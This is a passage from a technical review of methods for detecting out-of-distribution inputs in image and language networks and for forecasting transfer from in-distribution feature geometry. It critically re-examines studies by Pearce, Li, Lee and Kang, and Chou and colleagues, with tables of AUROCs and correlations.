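The published table gives the overlap for CIFAR-10 as 0.7. This must be a misprint for 10.7, because 100 − 89.3 is 10.7 and the average of 7.4 is correct only with that value.

The averages don't show how much the datasets differ. The softmax accounts for most of the error on clothing but very little on CIFAR-100. Pearce and colleagues also checked whether rounding probabilities to exactly 1 made entropy a worse score, and found no effect on these networks.

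The overlap figures are probably too high, because the method counts any misfit of the density model as overlap. Even a perfect model of the ID data would overstate the overlap. In the earlier example of two equally wide bell curves, ID values are centred on 0 and OOD values on 2. A perfect density model of the ID curve flags values far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 0.855. A detector designed for OOD values that lie to the right ranks values from low to high and gets 0.921, the best possible. The method would attribute all 14.5 missing points to overlap, although 6.6 of them are lost because the density model has no information about which side the OOD values are on.

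Pearce and colleagues also chose the density model's settings, such as the number of Gaussians and their shapes, by how well it detected the OOD data. This favours the density model and so inflates the share of the error attributed to the softmax. Good detection also doesn't show that a density model fits the ID data well. When Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50 and then made the fit steadily worse by moving the covariance towards the identity matrix, detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step.

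The share of the error attributed to the softmax is also ambiguous. Entropy is one formula applied to ten or a hundred probabilities, while the density model uses 512 features. Entropy could do worse because the last layer removed useful information, or because entropy summarizes the remaining information poorly. Fitting a density model to the logits would have helped to separate these explanations.

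Pearce and colleagues repeated the measurement with an EfficientNet pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on satellite pictures, tissue slides, pets, flowers or bean leaves. Entropy averaged 99.5% and the density model 100.0%, so both kinds of error nearly vanished. Pretraining probably helped, but the architecture also changed, and so did the datasets, some of which are easy to tell apart, such as flowers and satellite pictures.

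### Distance and uncertainty as the wrong questions

Li and colleagues used harder OOD data and drew a more pessimistic conclusion. They argue that neither label uncertainty nor distance from the training features shows whether an input came from a different distribution, and that no adjustment to the scores can fix this.

Output-based scores perform poorly. Across 14 ImageNet networks and three OOD datasets, at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, MSP accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average, and maximum logit, entropy and energy each accepted over 60%. With a ResNet-18, MSP accepted 83% of the ImageNet-OOD images and 71% of Textures. A very large DINOv2 model, ViT-G/14, still accepted 48% of Textures.

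Some of the other evidence is less general than it looks. The AUROC of about 0.6 on photographs with several objects comes from a subset of ID images with unusually high label uncertainty, so it does not represent typical performance. Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Output-based scores classified 95% to 96% of the sentence pairs in SNLI as ID. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so this is covariate shift, and a model that handles the new sentences well should be confident about them. QNLI, which comes from a question-answering task, is a fairer test. The detailed results show 83% to 88% of QNLI pairs classified as ID, while the main text gives a figure above 92%.

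For the features, Li and colleagues trained an *oracle*, a linear classifier that learns from labelled ID and OOD features and then sorts held-out images into the two groups. They used it to split the error of the Mahalanobis distance:

$$1 - A_{\text{Maha}} = \underbrace{(1 - A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{indistinguishable features}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{selected}} - A_{\text{Maha}})}_{\text{irrelevant directions}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{selected}})}_{\text{other}}$$

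Each $A$ is an AUROC, and $A_{\text{selected}}$ is the AUROC of a Mahalanobis distance restricted to the principal components that work best for that OOD dataset. If the plain distance had an AUROC of 0.75, the restricted one 0.86 and the oracle 0.88, then 12 points of error would come from indistinguishable features, 11 from irrelevant directions and 2 from other causes.

Choosing the directions produced the average gain of over ten points mentioned earlier, and for the two vision transformers it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are meant to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions using ID data alone, but on ImageNet-OOD they gave little or no improvement for the transformers.

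### Attempts to fix the problem

Li and colleagues then tested the usual remedies. They summed the normalised MSP and Mahalanobis scores to see whether each could compensate for the other's errors. The sum helped some networks on Textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, another of these remedies, was no more consistent.

*Outlier exposure* trains the network to spread its probabilities evenly over the known classes for images from an auxiliary dataset. Li and colleagues used it on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with the TIN-597 image collection as the outliers. Detection improved on most new-class datasets but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. Accuracy under covariate shift fell by over 10%. The method is therefore partly successful for an operator who only wants to flag new classes, but a poor choice for one who also needs correct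 labels on blurred photographs.

An explicit "unknown" class has a similar weakness. One network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. It flagged bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as unknown, but did badly on hamsters and mice.

One argument against using ensembles and Bayesian methods to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is that they measure *epistemic uncertainty*, or doubt about which parameters are right, by how much plausible networks disagree. With unlimited in-distribution (ID) data, that doubt would disappear, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist. Consistent with this argument, a Bayesian last layer on fixed ResNet-18 features got worse at detecting OOD inputs in one experiment as the training set grew.

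This experiment is weaker evidence about deep ensembles. A last layer on fixed features has few parameters, and enough data can determine them all. Whole networks can agree on every ID image and still disagree elsewhere, because the ID data doesn't constrain their outputs there. More ID data may not remove that disagreement, though the networks won't necessarily disagree on a given unfamiliar image.

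Scaling up models and their training data helps, but slowly. Even with ViT-G/14, trained with DINOv2 on internet-scale data, the oracle fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, and the best of six standard scores did worse. Some apparent benefits of scale are misleading. In a comparison of 54 networks, MSP detected ImageNet-OOD much better when pretraining had included ImageNet-21K, but ImageNet-OOD's images come from ImageNet-21K, so those networks had already trained on the supposedly new classes.

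### What the oracle measures

The oracle's error only limits linear classifiers, although Li and colleagues call it "irreducible" and write that no feature-based method could correct it. In the earlier example with ID features at (4, 1, 0) and OOD features at (4, 1, 9) and (4, 1, −9), a linear oracle fails even though the two groups don't overlap. An oracle trained on too few images can also miss a linear rule that exists.

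The restriction to linear classifiers may matter little in practice. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, trained both linear classifiers and small neural networks on the features of 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures, and the two did almost equally well. Their OOD datasets did not include ImageNet-OOD, where Li and colleagues found the most overlap, so the result may not hold there.

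Lee and Kang's main result raises a more serious problem. An oracle trains and tests on different images from the same OOD dataset, so it may learn to recognise that dataset instead of unfamiliar images in general. They measured this by training the same classifiers on all the OOD datasets but one and testing them on the one left out. For comparison, they used VarRatio, a score based on Mahalanobis distances that needs no OOD data. These are average AUROCs in per cent:

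| Detector | ImageNet, same OOD dataset | ImageNet, new OOD dataset | CIFAR-100, same OOD dataset | CIFAR-100, new OOD dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarRatio | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| Linear classifier | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |
| Neural network | 99.1 | 91.4 | 94.2 | 74.5 |

On ImageNet, the linear classifier beat VarRatio by 9.8 points when it was trained on the OOD dataset being tested, but by only 2.5 when it was not. On CIFAR-100, training on other OOD datasets made detection worse than using no OOD datasets.

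The reason is geometric. Each OOD dataset shifts the average features away from the ID average in some direction, and a linear classifier learns the direction it was shown. Lee and Kang measure separation by $d'$, the distance between the average scores of the two groups in standard deviations. Training on the other datasets instead of the tested one reduces $d'$ by

$$\lVert \Delta \rVert\,(1 - \cos\theta),$$

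where $\Delta$ is the shift of the tested dataset and $\theta$ is its angle to the average shift of the others. If the shifts are parallel, nothing is lost. If they are perpendicular, the classifier does no better than chance on the new dataset. For the full feature vectors of the ImageNet networks, the shift averaged about 3.55 and the cosine about 0.49. These values correspond to AUROCs of about 99% on the same dataset and 89% on a new one, close to the measured 98.9% and 91.7%.

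Lee and Kang also found what information made the classifiers so specific. They replaced the features with the image's distances to all the known classes. The classifier's AUROC on ImageNet fell by 8.3 points on a new OOD dataset when they kept each distance matched to its class, and by 3.1 when they sorted the distances first, which hides the classes. Much of what an oracle learns is apparently which known classes a particular OOD dataset resembles.

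This supports Li and colleagues' view that nobody can pick the right directions from ID data alone. But most of the gap between the oracle and ordinary detectors comes from knowing the OOD dataset in advance, so the gap is much larger than what a better general-purpose detector could gain from the same features.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, responds to Li and colleagues and largely agrees with them. For a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, a linear classifier trained on labelled features had an AUROC of 0.953, while the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances had 0.635. A short proof explains why such gaps arise. If ID and OOD features are bell-shaped with the same covariance, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance depends on how far the OOD average shifts, not on the direction of the shift. Unlike an oracle, such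 a detector can't concentrate on the one direction that matters, as in the earlier example with 512 features.

In Balachandran's tests on images, documents and text, the gap ranged from almost nothing, for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, to 0.29, for newsgroup posts about Mac hardware. But the methods had different inputs, since the supervised classifier used 77 measurements of how the network responds when parts of it are switched off, while the two distances used the features. Balachandran also withdrew an earlier finding that the gap grows as OOD data gets closer to ID data. The original measure of closeness was a detection score, and with an independent measure the correlation weakened from −0.79 to −0.035.

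Features can also lack a usable signal in networks without a softmax. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) studied networks that predict physical properties of materials, such as stiffness, and so have no classes. They held out groups such as oxides or cubic crystals as OOD data. Over 264 combinations of task, network and group, 15 detectors had average AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.53, and a linear classifier trained with OOD labels averaged only 0.54. The trained classifier was nearly perfect in a minority of cases, so some of these networks did keep the information needed to identify the OOD data.

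Yu and colleagues separate *encoder bottlenecks*, where even a trained classifier fails, from *method bottlenecks*, where it succeeds but the standard detectors fail. They are more careful than Li and colleagues about the first category, and say that their classifiers' results only put a limit on what classifiers of the same kind can extract. Whether a task falls into the second category depends on which detector the classifier is compared with. Two of their five tasks did when the comparison was with the average detector, but neither did when it was with the best one.

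### Training the same detector on outputs and on features

A direct test of information loss would train the same supervised detector twice, once on the logits and once on the features, with the same ID and OOD images. If the detector did better with the features, the last layer would have removed something useful, and the choice of score could not be the reason. None of the studies above does this, but for linear detectors algebra supplies part of the answer. A linear detector on the logits computes

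$$a \cdot \ell = a \cdot (Wz + b) = (W^\top a) \cdot z + a \cdot b,$$

which is also a linear detector on the features, with the weights $W^\top a$. The best linear detector on the features is therefore at least as good. If the network has fewer features than classes and its last layer has full rank, the reverse holds as well, because every set of feature weights equals $W^\top a$ for some $a$. The two detectors then have the same best AUROC.

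Three of the four networks in Li and colleagues' error split (ResNet-18, ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16) have fewer features than ImageNet has classes. If their last layers have full rank, the logits keep all the information in the features. An oracle trained on the logits could then in principle match the one trained on the features, although with limited data one might be easier to train than the other. So when the feature oracle beats MSP on these networks, MSP is missing signal that is still in the logits. Only the ResNet-50, with 2,048 features, could lose information in its last layer.

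Older work tested parts of this comparison. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) trained a decision tree on logits with labelled OOD images to find which logits mattered most. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019) plotted each image's smallest and largest logits and found that they helped separate correct predictions from errors. It concluded that softmax destroys this information, but softmax preserves the gap between the two logits, although the gap is hard to see on a plot of the probabilities when one is near 1 and the other near 0.

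The closest thing to a direct test is by Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*. They trained a second model to predict whether a CIFAR-10 network's label was correct. One version received only the network's final probabilities. The other received the outputs of linear probes on every layer, each trained to predict the class from that layer alone. They also repeated the experiment after replacing 30% of the labels with wrong ones, which lowered the network's accuracy from 90.4% to 77.4%. The OOD columns below add CIFAR-100 images to the test and count the network's label for each of them as an error:

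| Detector | Clean labels, ID | Clean labels, with OOD | Noisy labels, ID | Noisy labels, with OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression on final outputs | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Logistic regression on all layers | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Boosted trees on final outputs | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Boosted trees on all layers | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

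With clean labels, access to every layer added nothing, and with logistic regression it made the results worse. With noisy labels, the boosted trees raised the AUROC with OOD images from 0.72 to 0.84. Of those 12 points, 5 came from making better use of the same outputs and 7 from the internal layers. MSP therefore did not make full use of the outputs and also lacked information from the internal layers. Someone who compared MSP only with the all-layer detector would have attributed the whole gap to missing information.

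The test is indirect. Chen and colleagues trained the second model to find errors, without any OOD images, and the test mixes ordinary mistakes with unfamiliar images. Some of the all-layer version's advantage may also come from much earlier layers, so it can't show how much the last layer removed. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019) searches for the layer where ID and OOD inputs are furthest apart, because the features best suited to naming a class may be badly suited to recognising an unfamiliar input.

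## Forecasting how a model will transfer from in-distribution data alone

Suppose a team wants to identify flowers by reusing the encoder from one of several networks trained on ImageNet. It could train a linear probe on each encoder and keep the best one, but that requires labelled flower photographs, which the team may not have yet. The usual shortcut is to choose the network with the highest ImageNet accuracy. Chou and colleagues (ICLR 2026) looked for a marker that predicts probe accuracy better. Unlike the accuracy estimates for a shifted batch, a marker uses no new images. The best markers they found measure how the features vary within each class. Markers computed from the logits did worse, which they explain by claiming that outputs discard too much information.

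### Variation within a class

Because a new task may need differences that the original labels ignore, several markers measure how much variation is left within each class.

When neural collapse is complete, the features of each class all sit at the class centre. The centres lie at equal distances and equal angles around the overall average, each class vector $w_k$ points towards its own centre, and the classifier always picks the class with the nearest centre. Harun and colleagues measure how far the features have shrunk towards their centres with

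$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{K}\operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the features around their class centres, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the centres around the overall average, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. With a single feature, NC1 is the variance within classes divided by the variance between them, and then by the number of classes. If two classes have centres at 2 and −2 and a standard deviation of 1, NC1 is 1/4 ÷ 2 = 0.125. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.2, NC1 falls to 0.005. Lower values mean stronger collapse.

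The pseudo-inverse ignores any direction in which the class centres don't differ. Suppose the earlier network, which maps tabby cats to (4, 1, 9) and black cats to (4, 1, −9), maps dogs to points that vary in the same way around (1, 4, 0). All the variation within classes is along the third coordinate, where the two centres are equal, so NC1 is zero. By this measure the classes have collapsed completely, yet a linear probe could still separate tabby cats from black ones perfectly.

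Two other markers count the directions in which a class varies. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances of one class's features along its principal components. The *numerical rank* is the number of these variances that are at least a thousandth of the largest. The *participation ratio* is

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio equals $n$ when $n$ directions share the variance equally, and approaches 1 when one direction has nearly all of it. If the variances are 10, 5, 1, 0.02 and 0.005, the numerical rank is 4, because only the last is below the cut-off, here 0.01. The participation ratio is 2.04, because small variances contribute little to it. Chou and colleagues average both markers over the classes. Neither marker changes if every variance shrinks by the same factor, so a class can contract towards a point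 without affecting them.

### Effective dimension and utility

The markers that Chou and colleagues favour come from a framework called GLUE, short for Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency. GLUE treats each class as a *manifold*, here meaning the set of all weighted averages of the class's feature vectors. It measures how easily a linear classifier could separate two manifolds given only a few random combinations of the features. The *critical dimension* $N_{\text{crit}}$ is the smallest number of random combinations that leaves the manifolds separable at least half the time. A low value means the two classes are easy to separate.

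To compute it, GLUE draws a random vector $t$ and solves an optimisation problem that selects one point from each manifold. These *anchor points* resemble the support vectors of a standard linear classifier, because they are the points that matter most for separating the classes. Over many random vectors, each manifold's anchor points have an average, its centre, and each anchor point has a deviation from that centre. Three averages then describe the geometry:

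- $a$ is the squared length of the part of $t$ that lies in the plane spanned by the two anchor points, and equals $N_{\text{crit}}$.
- $b$ is the corresponding squared length for the two deviations alone.
- $c$ is a reduced version of $b$, which gets smaller as the centres become longer relative to the deviations.

For $P$ manifolds, the effective dimension, radius and utility are

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{b}{P}, \qquad R_{\text{eff}} = \sqrt{\frac{c}{b-c}}, \qquad \Psi_{\text{eff}} = \frac{c}{a},$$

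and substituting these definitions confirms that

$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\, D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\left(1 + R_{\text{eff}}^{-2}\right)}.$$

If the manifolds were spheres in unrelated random directions, the effective dimension would be the dimension of each sphere, and the effective radius would be the sphere's radius relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. Utility lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 0 as the manifolds collapse to points. Chou and colleagues interpret low utility as a sign that compression does little to make the classes easier to separate.

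With two manifolds, a radius of 1, a utility of 0.9 and an effective dimension of 10, the critical dimension is 20/1.8 = 11.1. Halving the effective dimension halves the critical dimension to 5.6. A lower effective dimension therefore makes the known classes easier to separate, but the hypothesis is that it also leaves less for a probe on new classes to use. This hypothesis can only apply to networks that have already learned their original task about equally well, because untrained networks have a very high effective dimension and also transfer badly.

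### Networks with similar accuracy that transfer differently

Chou and colleagues trained nine convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10, including three ResNets and three VGGs. For each architecture and optimiser, they trained 48 networks, one for every combination of four learning rates, four weight-decay strengths and three random seeds. All the networks had training accuracy above 99% and test accuracy between 88% and 95%. They then measured how accurately linear probes could classify CIFAR-100 images or, in some experiments, ImageNet images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels.

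The conference poster by Chou and colleagues gives the correlation between each marker and probe accuracy in 16 settings, where a setting is one combination of architecture, optimiser and new dataset. The table summarises these correlations. The last column averages their sizes, ignoring the signs:

| Marker on ID test data | Lowest | Highest | Positive in | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | −0.96 | 0.76 | 7 of 16 | 0.48 |
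| AUROC | −0.79 | 0.38 | 9 of 16 | 0.33 |
| Average entropy | −0.75 | 0.85 | 5 of 16 | 0.51 |
| NC1 | −0.50 | 0.89 | 13 of 16 | 0.45 |
| Distance within classes | 0.35 | 0.92 | 16 of 16 | 0.67 |
| Numerical rank | 0.30 | 0.89 | 16 of 16 | 0.62 |
| Participation ratio | 0.20 | 0.94 | 16 of 16 | 0.74 |
| Effective dimension | 0.62 | 0.95 | 16 of 16 | 0.83 |
| Effective utility | 0.62 | 0.94 | 16 of 16 | 0.81 |

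Networks with a higher effective dimension had more accurate probes in every setting. (One sentence on the poster mistakenly links larger values to failure, which contradicts the poster's own figure and the paper.) The participation ratio predicted probe accuracy nearly as well on most architectures, but was a weak predictor for VGG-19 and EfficientNet-B0 when trained with the AdamW optimiser.

Entropy was often a strong predictor too. Its correlation had an absolute value of at least 0.5 in 10 of the 16 settings, and its average absolute correlation was larger than NC1's. But the sign of the correlation changed between settings. For VGG-19, it was 0.85 with the optimiser SGD and −0.75 with AdamW. An engineer who learned from the SGD networks that higher entropy means better transfer would tend to pick the worst AdamW networks. The sign also changed for test accuracy, whose correlation was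 −0.96 for VGG-19 with SGD, the strongest in the figure, but 0.76 for ResNet-18 with AdamW.

The correlations are not all close to zero, so averaging the entropy does not seem to have removed everything relevant to transfer. But the information that remains seems to need a different interpretation for each architecture and optimiser, which makes average entropy a poor general-purpose marker.

The AUROC row is hard to interpret. The paper describes this marker as "averaged confidence (AUROC)", and the appendix doesn't define it. Since the marker uses only ID data, the two groups that an AUROC needs might be correct and incorrect predictions. If the marker were average confidence, its correlation should be close to that of average entropy with the sign reversed, on networks this accurate. But for DenseNet-121 with SGD, the correlations were 0.05 for AUROC and −0.63 for entropy. The paper also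 lists energy as a third logit-based marker, but the poster's figure has no column for it.

The 16 settings are less independent than they look. The two with ImageNet pictures seem to reuse the ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks from the CIFAR-100 experiments. The 48 networks in a setting also share only 16 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, so the significance levels on the poster are probably too optimistic. A high weight decay might lower both the effective dimension and the probe accuracy without one causing the other. In that case, the dimension could still be used to forecast transfer in similar networks, but raising it might not improve transfer.

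### When the classes stay the same

Chou and colleagues also tested the networks on CIFAR-10 images corrupted by noise, fog, brightness changes and other distortions, and the pattern did not hold. The images still belonged to the ten known classes, so no probe was needed. ID test accuracy was the best predictor of accuracy on these images, although it did not always work. Within-class variation may help a probe learn new categories, but it is less useful to a classifier that keeps its old ones.

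Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, report that geometry does predict accuracy under this kind of shift. They saved a ResNet-18 at many points during its training on CIFAR-10. At each checkpoint, they linked every feature vector to its nearest neighbours in the same class and computed properties of the resulting graphs. One property measured complexity and was related to the number of ways to connect all the points without loops. Its rank correlation with accuracy on shifted versions of CIFAR-10 was −0.88, so checkpoints with simpler graphs tended to have higher accuracy. The correlation collapsed or reversed when they shuffled the labels before building the graphs.

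However, the length of the feature vectors alone had a correlation of −0.91, so the graphs added little as a predictor. Comparing checkpoints is also easier than comparing finished networks, because accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images usually rises during training, and almost anything that changes steadily over the same period will correlate with it. The main comparison leaves out in-distribution accuracy and output-based scores, so it doesn't show that geometry predicts transfer better than either.

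### Choosing between two versions of an ImageNet network

Chou and colleagues chose effective dimension and utility as markers after seeing how well they worked on the CIFAR-10 networks, so a fairer test is to try them on networks that someone else trained. PyTorch offers two sets of trained weights for many ImageNet architectures. The newer set, v2, has higher ImageNet accuracy, usually because of a better training recipe. For 20 architectures, Chou and colleagues forecast which version would transfer better. They made a forecast only if one version had both a higher effective dimension and a higher utility, each by more than the sum of the two standard errors. They then trained linear probes on nine datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft, food and skin lesions.

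These three architectures show how much the results varied. All columns except effective dimension are accuracies in per cent:

| Network | Weights | Effective dimension | ImageNet | Flowers | Aircraft | Pets | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet_Y (1.6GF) | v1 | 11.06 | 77.95 | 87.46 | 42.75 | 92.30 | 40.26 |
| | v2 | 8.60 | 80.88 | 79.46 | 25.86 | 93.13 | 31.87 |
| WideResNet-50 | v1 | 9.19 | 78.47 | 81.14 | 27.64 | 92.02 | 32.46 |
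| | v2 | 10.59 | 81.60 | 82.29 | 28.03 | 93.20 | 35.41 |
| ViT-L/16 | v1 | 9.56 | 85.15 | 99.58 | 45.48 | 95.99 | 58.39 |
| | v2 | 6.49 | 88.06 | 99.43 | 55.84 | 96.51 | 66.18 |

The RegNet version with the higher effective dimension was 17 points better on aircraft, even though it was three points worse on ImageNet. The geometric markers also correctly predicted that v2 of the WideResNet would transfer better. For ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer, they predicted that v1 would transfer better, but v2 was ten points better on aircraft.

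In the headline result, geometry was right in 73.02% of comparisons and ID accuracy in 37.22%, but these percentages use different denominators. The paper's table lists 14 architectures, or 126 comparisons, and geometry was right in 92 of them. According to the text, the markers yielded forecasts for 15 architectures, and the poster's table includes the fifteenth, a ResNeXt with five correct forecasts out of nine. Adding it gives 97 of 135, or 71.9%. The ID accuracy figure equals 67/180, so it apparently covers all 20 architectures, including those for which geometry yielded no forecast. On the same 126 comparisons, ID accuracy was right in only 40, or 31.7%, so the mismatch makes geometry's lead look slightly smaller than it was.

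ID accuracy is a weak opponent in this test, because it always favours v2. A rule that ignores the networks and always chooses v1 does much better:

| Rule | Right out of 126 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Higher effective dimension and utility | 92 | 73.0% |
| Always choose v1 | 85 | 67.5% |
| Higher ImageNet accuracy (always v2) | 40 | 31.7% |

Geometry favoured v1 for 13 of the 14 architectures, so it could differ from the constant rule only on the WideResNet. There it was right eight times and the constant rule was right once, which accounts for all of the difference of seven. The table is good evidence that the newer weights often transfer worse and have a lower effective dimension, but much weaker evidence that effective dimension can be used to identify the exceptions, because only one architecture tests that.

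The evidence is also less varied than it might seem from 126 comparisons, because eight of the 14 architectures are RegNets and the nine results for each architecture are related. Every comparison counts equally, so a 17-point gap on aircraft has the same weight as the WideResNet's 0.03-point gap on skin lesions.

Predictions from geometry were least accurate for two large vision transformers. They were right on one of nine datasets for ViT-H/14, with one tie, and on four of nine for ViT-L/16, although ViT-L/16 had the largest drop in effective dimension in the table. For v1 of these transformers, training on ImageNet adjusted only a linear classifier on top of an encoder pretrained on other data, while for v2 it adjusted the whole network. These pairs are unusual because they test whether fine-tuning on ImageNet harms a good general encoder, rather than which of two ImageNet recipes is better.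 The smaller ViT-B/16 had the same kind of pair, and predictions from geometry were right on seven of nine datasets. Without the three transformers, they were right in 80 of 99 comparisons, and the constant rule was right in 73.

Forecast accuracy also depended on the type of new data. The forecasts were right for all 14 architectures on food and for 13 on flowers, but for only seven on scenes and four on pets. ImageNet already includes many dog breeds, so the pets dataset requires distinctions close to those the networks had learned. A network that has specialised in ImageNet may lose little on such a task.

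Other measures of the features did about as well. NC1, numerical rank, participation ratio and within-class distance, alone or paired with each other or with the GLUE measures, were right in 62% to 76% of their comparisons. Each measure or pair could abstain on different architectures, so small differences between these percentages mean little. But nothing here suggests that the more complicated GLUE measures are necessary.

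The choice of version also matters less if the team can retrain the whole network. When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks on flowers and cars, both versions reached similar accuracy, although v1 sometimes learned faster at first.

### Other evidence on compression and transfer

Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments independently. The closest match, *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry*, is an earlier version of the same study. It computed the markers from ID training data, and the later paper found similar correlations with training and test data.

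Comparing layers within a single network gives similar evidence. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) trained linear probes on successive layers, using ten CIFAR-100 classes that were new to the network. In the later layers, which the paper calls the tunnel, probe accuracy fell along with the numerical rank of the features. Training the original network on more classes shortened the tunnel, so the drop began at a later layer. Distinguishing more classes presumably requires the network to keep more of the variation between images.

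Harun and colleagues found that collapse helps detection but hurts transfer, and this trade-off also appeared across the layers of a single VGG17 trained on 100 ImageNet classes. NC1 had a correlation of −0.60 with the error of probes on new classes and 0.77 with the share of OOD images that an energy detector accepted. A marker that gives higher scores to networks that detect OOD images easily could therefore favour networks that transfer badly.

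Their results are less consistent between networks. An ordinary VGG17 had an NC1 of 0.77 and accepted 95% of OOD images. The uncollapsed layer of their modified VGG17 had an NC1 of 2.18 but accepted fewer, 88%. Two other VGG17 encoders had almost the same NC1, 1.31 and 1.40, but their probe errors on new classes were 45% and 52%. They differed in how they normalised activations and whether training explicitly encouraged spread-out features. So NC1 isn't the only thing that matters, which may be why it was an inconsistent marker in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Chou and colleagues point out that the earlier work mostly compared layers, while choosing a model requires comparing networks.

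*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) compared 52 ImageNet networks and found that a higher participation ratio in the last features went with higher ImageNet accuracy (correlation 0.50, or 0.67 after adjusting for the number of parameters). The study predicts accuracy on the original classes and computes the participation ratio from all classes together, so it is not a replication. If every class collapsed to a point and the 1,000 centres were evenly spaced, this pooled participation ratio would be 999, even though no variation would remain within any class. A high pooled value can therefore result from collapse, unlike a high value within each class, which indicates that variation remains.

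The best amount of compression may also depend on how many labelled examples the new task provides. *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* (John, 2026) describes a theory that SueYeon Chung, a researcher on the marker study, developed with Albert Wakhloo and William Slatton. It predicts that compressed features work better when examples are scarce and higher-dimensional ones when they are plentiful. The researchers found this trend in artificial networks and in recordings from rat brains. The CIFAR-100 probes had 50,000 training images, so the advantage of high-dimensional features there might not hold for a team with ten photographs of each flower.

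### Whether the outputs had lost the information

Chou and colleagues write only that markers such as entropy "appear to" discard too much. They did not measure how much information about transfer the outputs or the features contained. Effective dimension is also a single number, so either the features contain something that the logits lack, or average entropy summarizes the logits poorly.

The correlations offer some indirect support for loss in the last layer. In the example with tabby and black cats, the probe needs variation that changes neither the logits nor NC1. Distance within classes, numerical rank, participation ratio and effective dimension can respond to variation in any direction. These four had positive correlations in all 16 settings, while the correlations for entropy, AUROC and NC1 changed sign. This is what one would expect if much of the useful variation lay in directions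 that don't affect the logits. But the markers also differ in other ways. For instance, NC1 depends on how far apart the class centres are, and the others mostly don't.

The ImageNet results are harder to explain this way. The geometric markers were right in 39 of 45 comparisons on ViT-B/16 and the four smallest RegNets in the table, a higher rate than on the other architectures. These five have fewer than 1,000 features, so if their last layers have full rank, the logits determine the features exactly and contain whatever information the markers used.

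Chou and colleagues included no markers from the logits in the ImageNet comparison, so there is no evidence that such markers fail on it. Average entropy might have separated v1 from v2 quite easily. The newer recipes often include *label smoothing*, which trains a network to give the correct class slightly less than full probability, and Harun and colleagues note that it strengthens neural collapse. With a smoothing of 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the ideal output has an entropy of about 1.01 nats, compared with zero for ordinary labels. Label smoothing could therefore raise the entropy, compress the features and harm transfer. However, the CIFAR-10 experiments would not have shown whether to prefer high or low entropy, because the sign varied so much.

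A direct test would compute each class's participation ratio from both the features and the ten logits of a CIFAR-10 network. If the logit version predicted probe accuracy just as well, the problem would be averaging the entropy, not relying on outputs. If only the feature version worked, the last layer would be the more likely cause. Splitting the features into the part that determines the logits and the part in the last layer's null space, then computing the participation ratio for each, would narrow down the cause further. The code for the original experiments is public, and each CIFAR-10 network takes one to three hours to train on a single GPU.

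## Token entropy and hidden states in language models

A language model makes a series of classifications. It receives text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. At every layer and token position, the model computes a vector called a *hidden state*. The last layer's hidden state corresponds to an image classifier's features.

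Researchers who study language models mostly want to detect wrong answers rather than OOD questions. The comparisons below therefore mainly test error detection. Distribution shift matters when a detector trained on one set of questions has to work on another.

### What the output layer keeps

An image classifier's last layer often has a null space because the network has more features than classes. Language models have the opposite shape. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, studied Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model with 3,584 numbers in each hidden state and a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. If $h$ is the last hidden state and $W$ has one row of weights per token, the logits are $\ell = Wh$. If $W$ has full rank, the complete logits determine the hidden state exactly:

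$$h = (W^\top W)^{-1} W^\top \ell$$

A model's full set of token probabilities determines $h$, the hidden state after the final normalisation, unless moving $h$ in some direction changes every logit by the same amount. This normalisation usually discards the vector's original length. In practice, rounding limits how accurately $h$ can be recovered, and a commercial service may show users only a few of the probabilities.

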